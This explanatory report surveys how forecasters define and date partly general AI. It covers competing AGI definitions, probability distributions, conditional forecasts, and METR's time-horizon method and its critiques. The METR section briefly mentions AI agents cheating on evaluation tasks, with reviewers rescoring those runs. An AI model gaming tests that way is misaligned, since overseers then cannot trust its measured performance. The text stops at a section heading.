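# Forecasting when partly general AI will match human reliability and productivity

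## What is being forecast and how a forecast is built

Forecasts of partly general artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will do a broad range of human work, though not all of it, about as reliably and productively as competent people. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around these estimates, which range from 2027 to after 2050. The estimates differ partly because forecasters are often predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, attributes much of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions. It also reports that plenty of real disagreement remains, and that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

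### An AI in a remote office job

Suppose a small company hires an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, to replace an office assistant who works from home. The assistant answers suppliers' emails, keeps the accounts, writes a monthly report, prepares slides and chases late payments. The agent can fall short of a competent person on three separate scales.

One is breadth, or how many of these kinds of task the agent can do at all. Breadth is harder to judge than a checklist suggests, since an agent may manage most of a task and miss the part that matters. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found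 no major errors when he checked it. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick complained, but it had not detected the problems itself.

Reliability is how often the agent completes a task correctly, and how consistent and predictable its failures are. If an assistant always botches invoices in foreign currencies, the company can send those invoices to someone else, but if the errors are random, somebody has to check everything. What an AI "can do" also depends on how reliably it has to do it. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, forecasts what AIs will be able to do at the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It expects them to succeed half the time on tasks that would take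 a person years or even decades, but 90% of the time only on tasks that would take hours or days.

Productivity, the third scale, is the useful output the agent delivers for a given time and cost, compared with a human worker's. An invented example shows how it depends on reliability. A person writes the monthly report in three hours at $30 an hour, which costs $90. The agent drafts it for $5, and a manager paid $40 an hour spends an hour checking the draft, for a total of $45. If one draft in four is so bad that a person must start again, the average cost rises to $67.50. If half the drafts are that bad, it reaches $90 and the company saves nothing. The price of running the model also matters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, a post from the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many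 tasks.

The research group Epoch AI has tried something close to this thought experiment on its own work. In February its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his tasks to AI, and the AI failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, then tested AI on a wider collection of the group's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded it by the standard they expect of staff. By October the best models averaged 65%. The following month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing models. Hong and colleagues give reasons why benchmark results differ from performance on real work: benchmarks often measure progress against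 earlier AI rather than against people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

A score of 65% could come from an agent that does about two-thirds of every task well, or from one that does some tasks perfectly and others hardly at all. A forecaster has to work out which, because an employer would treat the two agents very differently.

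### A milestone without an agreed definition

"Partially general" describes a region on the three scales with no agreed boundaries. The better-known term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not much better defined; Sarma and colleagues treat it as a family of related concepts and list eight. Forecasters therefore pick named milestones, each with its own wording, and estimate when each will be reached.

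The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the vagueness is tolerable. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers on the plain can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud, for example by packing ropes, even though they will disagree about when they entered it. Similarly, the concept of AGI is most useful from a distance and becomes less useful as AI enters the cloud, which is roughly where Ord places current systems.

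A reader objected that Ord's threshold, AI capable of civilisation-scale change, was too vague to settle any argument, and that forecasters should look for something measurable. Ord replied that a crisp definition creates a different problem. If the milestone is AI that could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, the date depends on the last few jobs, and some of those may stay with humans for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have little to do with what AI can do. Both have a point, and the trade-off has no clean solution. A precise milestone lets people check the forecast later, but its date may depend on a detail that no one cared about.

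### A spread of dates

Forecasters who take uncertainty seriously spread 100% of probability over all the years in which the milestone might arrive, instead of naming a single year. They leave some of it for "much later or never". The invented forecast below, made at the end of 2026, is for when an agent could do the office assistant's whole job.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
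|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 22% | 32% |
| 2029 | 16% | 48% |
| 2030 | 12% | 60% |
| 2031 | 9% | 69% |
| 2032 | 7% | 76% |
| 2033–2035 | 12% | 88% |
| After 2035, or never | 12% | – |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028, with a probability of 22%. But the forecaster gives the milestone only a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and so thinks it will probably take longer. The median, the date at which the running total of probability passes 50%, falls early in 2030. The quartiles, the dates at which the total passes 25% and 75%, fall in 2028 and 2032, and half of the probability lies between them.

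The mode comes before the median because the distribution is skewed to the right. The milestone cannot arrive in the past, but it can arrive very late, which creates a long, thin tail that pulls the median later without moving the mode. There is also a reason specific to AI to expect this shape. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an analysis by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that spending on computing power and research staff cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030. If the milestone has not come by then, progress will probably slow, and the remaining probability will be spread over many later years.

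Newspapers have mixed these numbers up. In April 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story of rapid AI progress set mostly in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When they published new estimates some months afterwards, several outlets reported that the experts had pushed back their doomsday. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a correction from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, points out that the articles had compared an old mode with new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but measuring from 2027 made the shift look bigger than it was.

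Many forecasts come from a computer model with a dozen uncertain inputs, and the same correction warns that setting every input to its median can give a date far from the median forecast. Suppose two hurdles remain, one after the other, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each hurdle is one year, so adding the medians gives two years. But both hurdles take one year only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). In another 48% of cases, one hurdle takes five years and the total is six, which is the true median.

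A single number doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is, so Ord prefers to quote an 80% interval, from the date with a 10% chance to the date with a 90% chance. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI soon, but in Ord's essay his interval for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

### Forecasts with an "if" attached

Many published dates are conditional on an assumption, most commonly that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give their dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they urge the industry to pause, which would break that assumption. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that timelines get longer if companies or governments act together to limit the pace.

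A forecaster can remove the condition that there is no slowdown by averaging the probabilities with and without one, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose a forecaster gives the office-assistant milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 if there is no slowdown and 20% if there is one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. The forecaster's median arrival date is therefore before 2030 if there is no slowdown but 2030 or later overall, even though their view of the technology hasn't changed.

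Forecasters leave other conditions unstated, or put them in an introduction that few people read. Sarma and colleagues mostly assume that investment and improvement continue, though perhaps at varying rates. They call a long stagnation plausible but don't develop that scenario. They also want more conditional forecasts. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. The official would learn more by asking for the chance under policy A and under policy B.

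### When a capability exists and when people use it

The agent in the example might work perfectly in a company's laboratory years before an ordinary firm uses one. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it becomes part of widely used products; and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the last, so a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right.

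How long the gaps will last is an open question. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI could spread faster because it doesn't need new wiring in every building. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but trying a chatbot is a much smaller step than letting an agent handle the company accounts, which requires an employer to give it access to its systems and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, which electricity could not do.

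### The steps in order

Most quantitative forecasts of AI go through the same five steps, although some writers skip one or leave it to intuition.

1. Choose a milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, chose the point at which the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. Choose an indicator, something measurable that rises as the milestone gets nearer. Their original indicator was the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, an independent evaluator, measures it for coding.
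3. Set the level of the indicator that counts as arrival. Here Lifland and colleagues are frank about a "huge" weakness, which is that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to their milestone, or whether any finite one does.
4. Estimate the growth rate, usually as a doubling time. According to 80,000 Hours, the length of coding, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has since been doubling every four.
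5. Adjust for feedback and obstacles. AI that helps with AI research could shorten the doubling time, while shortages of money, chips or suitable training data could lengthen it.

Steps three and four combine into a formula. If the indicator stands at N today, must reach L, and doubles every D months, the wait is D × log₂(L/N) months. If the time horizon is now 8 hours and the milestone needs 2,000 hours, about a working year, the horizon must grow 250-fold. That is roughly eight doublings, which would take 32 months at the recent rate and 56 at the older one. If a working month of 167 hours is enough, the wait at the recent rate falls to under 18 months. So the arrival level, which is largely a guess, affects the forecast about as much as the growth rate, which people can measure.

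One response is to repeat the calculation with a different indicator. In August, Lifland and colleagues added company revenue and uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. They prefer uplift. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Agreement between indicators is somewhat reassuring, but they could all fail to reflect the same obstacle.

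The last step is usually a judgement, which can move a date in either direction. In January 2026, Eli Lifland's personal median for full coding automation was about a year and a half later than the model's. For AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything, his median was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. The AI Futures Project publishes both the model's output and the adjusted date, which it calls an "all-things-considered" forecast, so a reader comparing two dates needs to know which kind each one is.

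As of late 2026, AI agents can write large programs, find software flaws that experts had missed for decades and solve long-standing mathematical problems. When told to start a business, Fable 5.2 screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students, though nobody has tested whether it could run the company. Current forecasts start at 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to take over AI research. 80,000 Hours reads the trends as pointing to a digital worker that can do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047.

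## Definitions of near-human capability

The forecasts for 2027 and 2047 use different definitions of near-human AI. Such definitions vary on four criteria, and few specify all of them: how much human work the system must cover, how good it must be and compared with whom, how long it must work unsupervised, and how much it may cost.

### Grades of skill

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates AI systems separately on breadth and skill. A system is general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or a little better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th, and an "exceptional" system the 99th, while a "superhuman"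 system is better than everyone.

The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. Beating a randomly chosen person would be a much easier and not very interesting test. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that employers fill most jobs with specialists.

A general system's grade is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better at some and worse at others. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as emerging AGI overall, but competent at short essays and simple programming. They don't put a number on "most", and they concede that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks. The grades don't cover physical work or require deployment. A system qualifies if it could do the tasks, even if legal or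 social obstacles keep it out of workplaces. The grades also ignore price, so a system that cost a thousand dollars an hour could still be a competent AGI.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses a similar ladder but includes autonomy and mistakes. His chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, in *Keep the Future Human*, starts from the objection that there is no single "human level", because people differ enormously and an AI can be far above them in one ability and far below in another. Aguirre's "weak" AGI performs a broad range of tasks about as well as an average person or typical professional. His "partial" AGI does most tasks at expert level with "significant but limited autonomy", and produces dependable technical work with only occasional dumb mistakes. "Full" AGI does roughly all intellectual work at or above the level of top experts, without supervision, which Aguirre acknowledges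 no human could do.

Partial AGI is probably the closest of these definitions to partly general AI that an employer could depend on. But "occasionally" is not quantified, so two forecasters could not use the definition to settle a bet.

### Uneven abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

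| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

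Researchers call such a profile "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for retaining what it learned from experience, a combination rarely seen in people. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the totals are out of date, but the unevenness explains why AI is so hard to place on a human scale. Colleagues can reasonably assume that a person who writes a good legal brief can also remember last week's meeting, but they have to check whether an AI can.

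The total can also mislead, because two systems with the same score may not be equally useful. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, but as an office assistant it would have to relearn the details of its job every morning. One that earned nine points for each ability would also score 90 and might be an excellent assistant. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score measures "human-level" rather than "economy-level" AI and doesn't directly predict automation. Todd doubts that even 100 would be enough, since some missing abilities will be hard to test for.

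### Definitions based on paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition covers breadth, skill and autonomy but does not specify which humans the system must outperform or whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues object that some signs of intelligence, such as emotional understanding, may have no clear economic value. They also worry that a definition based on value might mean waiting for companies to deploy a system before it could count as AGI. They place the charter's definition at their "exceptional" level, well above the "competent" level where they place many others.

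Other definitions set economic thresholds. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing, lists profits of $100 billion and world economic growth of 10% among the proposals. Accountants could check the profits, but a company might earn them from a fairly narrow product. METR itself uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months. Project length matters because an AI can do every afternoon-long task in a project well and still lose track of the whole.

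The term "drop-in remote worker" comes from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Todd describes it as an AI that an employer could hire for almost any remote job, including scientific research. The employer would give it an account and a manager, like any new employee, and would not have to reorganise the work around its weaknesses.

Anthropic's "powerful AI" is a much higher bar. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the description by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive: a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and able to carry out tasks lasting weeks by itself. Its owner could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. To make this testable, Redwood Research translated it into three capabilities:

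- automating AI research completely or almost completely;
- doing the same for the remote part of scientific research at any given company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
- automating the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies to do perhaps a quarter of such work in America at once.

Redwood Research would call Anthropic's prediction clearly wrong if AI obviously could do none of these by July 2027.

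The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. It has one of the most exact definitions of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

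The reference to 2025 stops the bar from rising as workers get better with AI. The word "every" makes the definition very strict, because an AI that passed in every occupation but one, and managed 89% of the tasks in that one, would fail. The cost limit is loose, since an AI that replaced a $40-an-hour employee could cost $200 an hour and still qualify, though few employers would buy it. Even with this much detail, the definition still depends on judgement, because the panel forecasts the date when more than half its members will agree that AGI exists. In a footnote to the same post, the institute summarises the bar as "top human performance", which is stricter than the 90th percentile.

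Surveys of AI researchers have used two even broader milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could completely take over every occupation. The 2023 survey's median date for full automation was 2116, nearly 70 years after its median for HLMI, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Since an occupation is largely a set of tasks, full automation should instead arrive with HLMI or very soon after.

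### Checklists

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, defines levels of AI capability with lists of tests so that it can settle its questions later without dispute. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists the four tests for "weakly general" AI. The system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person. It must score at least 90% on multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge of the world. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, reading the exam from images of its pages. It must also explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game, with less than 100 hours of play.

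A typical college-educated person could do all four, but nobody earns a living from any of them, and a system could pass all of the tests and still be useless in an office. A system able to pass may also have existed for a while without anyone testing it on the Atari game. The site's harder question, on the first "general" AI, adds a test of physical skill, in which the system must assemble a model car from its instructions. It must also pass a longer Turing test, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve programming problems.

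### Milestones on the way to automated research

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and instead forecasts a series of milestones, three of which matter most here. The Automated Coder (AC) is the coding milestone in the project's August forecast, reached when a company would rather lay off its engineers than stop using AI. The project defines the AC more precisely in its computer model, where an AI using 5% of the company's computing power must be as productive alone as the human programmers would be without any AI.

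A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also have research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. Lifland and colleagues say AI reaches the SAR level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The model allows 1% of the company's computing power for this part of the work.

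Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work. Under the model's definition, an AI with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at one time using at most half of the country's AI computing power, which serves as a limit on cost. Lifland and colleagues have since described TED-AI more loosely as AI that can automate all white-collar work. If Ord's argument about the last few jobs is right, going from 95% to all could take a long time.

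AC and SAR are narrow milestones. An AC might be very bad at other work, such as chasing late payments. Forecasts of general AI include both milestones because automating AI research could bring all other AI capabilities sooner.

It may be hard to tell when a company has reached AC, since no company is likely to dismiss its engineers to find out. A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier forecast in the series, raised this problem and added that AI might make development 10 or 100 times faster before a company could lay off its engineers. In that case, the milestone would come after most of the change it was meant to signal.

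### Removing the humans

Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, has built a scale based on how much output would fall if the humans disappeared. In farming the answer has always been 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters do nothing without people to run them. Cotra guesses that losing the machines would also cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

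Cotra marks three points as the loss shrinks. Machines reach adequacy when they can first produce anything by themselves, however badly. They reach parity when removing them would reduce output more than removing the people would. They reach supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. The invented figures below illustrate the three points.

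| Stage | Output with both | Without humans | Without machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farm today | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| Parity | 100 | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 105 | 10 |

Full automation of AI research, as Cotra defines it, falls between parity and supremacy. It arrives when the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff with less than a 25% slowdown in its progress on relevant benchmarks. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary", and a forecaster could choose 5% for a harder milestone or 50% for an easier one. AC fits on the same scale, because a company that would rather lose its engineers than its AI has reached parity in coding.

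This approach avoids listing every task and deciding who counts as an expert. It also allows for bottlenecks, because a single missing skill that stops the work will show up as a large loss. However, people can seldom observe the loss, since no one would hand research over to AI as soon as it was barely able to do it. Cotra thought that AI research had not reached adequacy and that teams of agents left alone would get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been shocked to learn that it had.

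Cotra has also proposed a milestone that depends on deployment, which Morris and colleagues wanted to keep out of definitions. In an earlier post in Planned Obsolescence, from January 2026, she described a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died, using the factories, robots and power stations that support them. However capable the AI, the milestone would not be met if people still ran the power stations. Cotra regards this requirement as an advantage because she expects companies to automate the whole supply chain within a couple of years of being able to.

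The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, we can learn little about jobs from a definition based purely on capability, however exact.

### One system under every definition

A hypothetical system shows how much the choice of definition matters. It does no physical work, but it matches the median professional on 85% of remote workers' tasks at half the cost. It fails at the other 15% in odd ways. For example, it drafts a contract well but then loses track of which version the client signed.

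| Definition | Has it arrived? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (DeepMind) | Yes, probably | Median skill on most tasks is enough, if it can also learn new skills |
| Expert AGI (DeepMind) | No | It is not at the 90th percentile |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably not | It matches people and does not outperform them |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Almost certainly not | The odd failures suggest a missing ability |
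| Weak AGI (Aguirre) | Yes | Typical professional skill across a broad range |
| Partial AGI (Aguirre) | No | Too little skill and too many mistakes |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | No | It is far below Nobel Prize level |
| Drop-in remote worker | Unclear | Depends on how the failures are spread |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Unclear | None of the four tests is a work task |
| General AI (Metaculus) | No | It cannot assemble the model car |
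| AGI (LEAP) | No | It passes on cost and fails on skill |
| HLMI and full automation of labour | No | Both include the tasks it fails |
| AC | Unclear | Depends on how well it codes |
| SAR and TED-AI | No | Both require the skill of top experts |
| Adequacy and parity (Cotra) | Unclear | Depends on whether work can continue without the failed tasks |
| Supremacy (Cotra) | No | People still add something |

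The system clearly or probably meets only two of the definitions, although many companies would want to buy it. Whether it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter is debatable. Doing the same work at half the price arguably counts as outperforming people, but if the definition includes physical work, a system that only does remote tasks may not cover most of the economy.

Several of the verdicts are unclear because "85% of tasks" could describe two very different systems. Suppose each job consists of 20 kinds of task. If the failures are scattered at random, the chance that the system can do all 20 is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, so it could take over about one remote job in 25. If the failures all fall in certain occupations, it could take over as many as 85% of jobs and be useless in the rest. Most employers could use the second system as something close to a drop-in worker, but they could use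 the first only as an assistant to a human colleague.

Cotra's 25% threshold is easy to misapply in a similar way. A system that fails 15% of research tasks would pass if the tasks were independent and equally valuable. But if it fails at a task the others depend on, such as telling whether an experiment has worked, its success on the other 85% may produce nothing.

If the system cost ten times as much as a person, it would still count as competent AGI and weak AGI, though hardly any employer would use it.

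### Whether AGI already exists

Some people think AI has already reached this milestone. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models of the day were AGI because they could discuss and attempt almost anything. Morris and colleagues answered that generality without reliable performance is not enough. When the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition, Cotra called the question "not the most interesting fight" but replied that the model still could not do useful things that people do, such as running a profitable vending machine. She blamed weaknesses in on-the-job learning and long-term memory, which she thought better software around the model would not fix.

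The argument came back in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test. AGI had once been a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer was and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) that AGI has become a marketing term.

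Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in one set-up and under two-thirds in another, though the test's makers warn that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The same week, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. The AGI Society uses this case to distinguish abilities spread across several systems from the abilities of one general system. The distinction might not matter to an employer with access to all the systems, but it does matter for the Metaculus questions, for example, which require a single system.

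The claim is true on Aguirre's weak definition, and he was already giving models from 2024 as examples. Competent AGI is the hardest case to judge. In early 2026, Todd found that no prominent definition had been met, and he listed as gaps any project longer than a couple of days, simple web navigation and learning from experience. Models have improved a lot since then, and parts of his list may be out of date. But Hong found more recently that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its staff, which counts against the claim. So does Mollick's literature course, where the model fixed faults quickly but did not notice them on its own. Todd counts judging one's own work among the metacognitive skills in DeepMind's definition. The claim is false on the definitions that require expert skill at nearly everything, including LEAP's AGI and TED-AI.

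Todd also thinks that announcing AGI too early does some harm, because people who hear that AGI is here and see life go on much as before may conclude that it was never a big deal. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and she expects that many who say AGI already exists would find that forecast absurd.

### How far a definition can move a date

Cotra writes that for someone whose timelines are a few years long, changing the definition of powerful AI "can easily double or triple" the median forecast. This is mostly because a difference of a few years is large relative to a short wait. She guessed that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more, so the wait is about two, four or five years depending on the definition. In 2020, her median for AI as transformative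 as the Industrial Revolution was 2050, and a three-year difference would have changed that 30-year wait by only a tenth.

Forecasters disagree about how many years separate the milestones. Lifland and colleagues now expect SAR in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, because they think automated research would quickly supply the missing abilities. If they are right, choosing the harder milestone adds months to a forecast, but it could add a decade if each remaining ability needs its own training data and years of work.

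## Measuring reliability

Forecasters need to know how often AI fails and in what pattern, because random failures are harder to manage than predictable ones. METR's time horizon, the most widely used metric, mostly measures how often AI fails.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which has five steps.

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear goal, so a program can score the result as a success or a failure. The set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 of them, and 31 would take a person eight hours or longer.
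2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. The AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated and rescore them.
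4. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. The chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/T)^β), where T is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The 50% horizon is T, and the 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A series of short tasks also doesn't count as one long task. For example, a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one.

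In early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12 hours literally because the model could do nearly every task in the set, and the remaining hard tasks were too few to distinguish it from a much stronger model. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

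METR's November results added much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the horizon is still doubling every few months. But most of the human times in the new results are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them.

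### Objections to the tasks and the timings

Missing timings were already a problem in the older set. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used a value from an expert instead. For the rest, it typically had about four attempts per task. METR also leaves out failed attempts when calculating task length, although the people who failed would presumably have needed longer.

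ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to test how much these issues matter. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the trend could be wrong too.

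Another objection is that human time may be a poor guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI systems and compared the result with how long the task took people. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, took a large one. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so nobody can tell from a chart alone whether a new model is a large improvement or a small one.

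The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to unusual machine-learning problems and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, though the error bars overlap. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in other domains, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

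Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how people use the chart, often to imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR agrees that the chart can't support that claim. The chart's tasks are much cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR has found that agents do worse when the work is messier or when people grade it as a whole. The human times are also those of someone new to the project. An employee who knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much faster, so an AI that can do the task may still be unable to do two hours of that employee's ordinary work.

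These objections cast more doubt on the level of the horizon than on its trend. That is a problem for forecasters, because they have to compare today's level with a guess about the level their milestone requires.

### How errors compound

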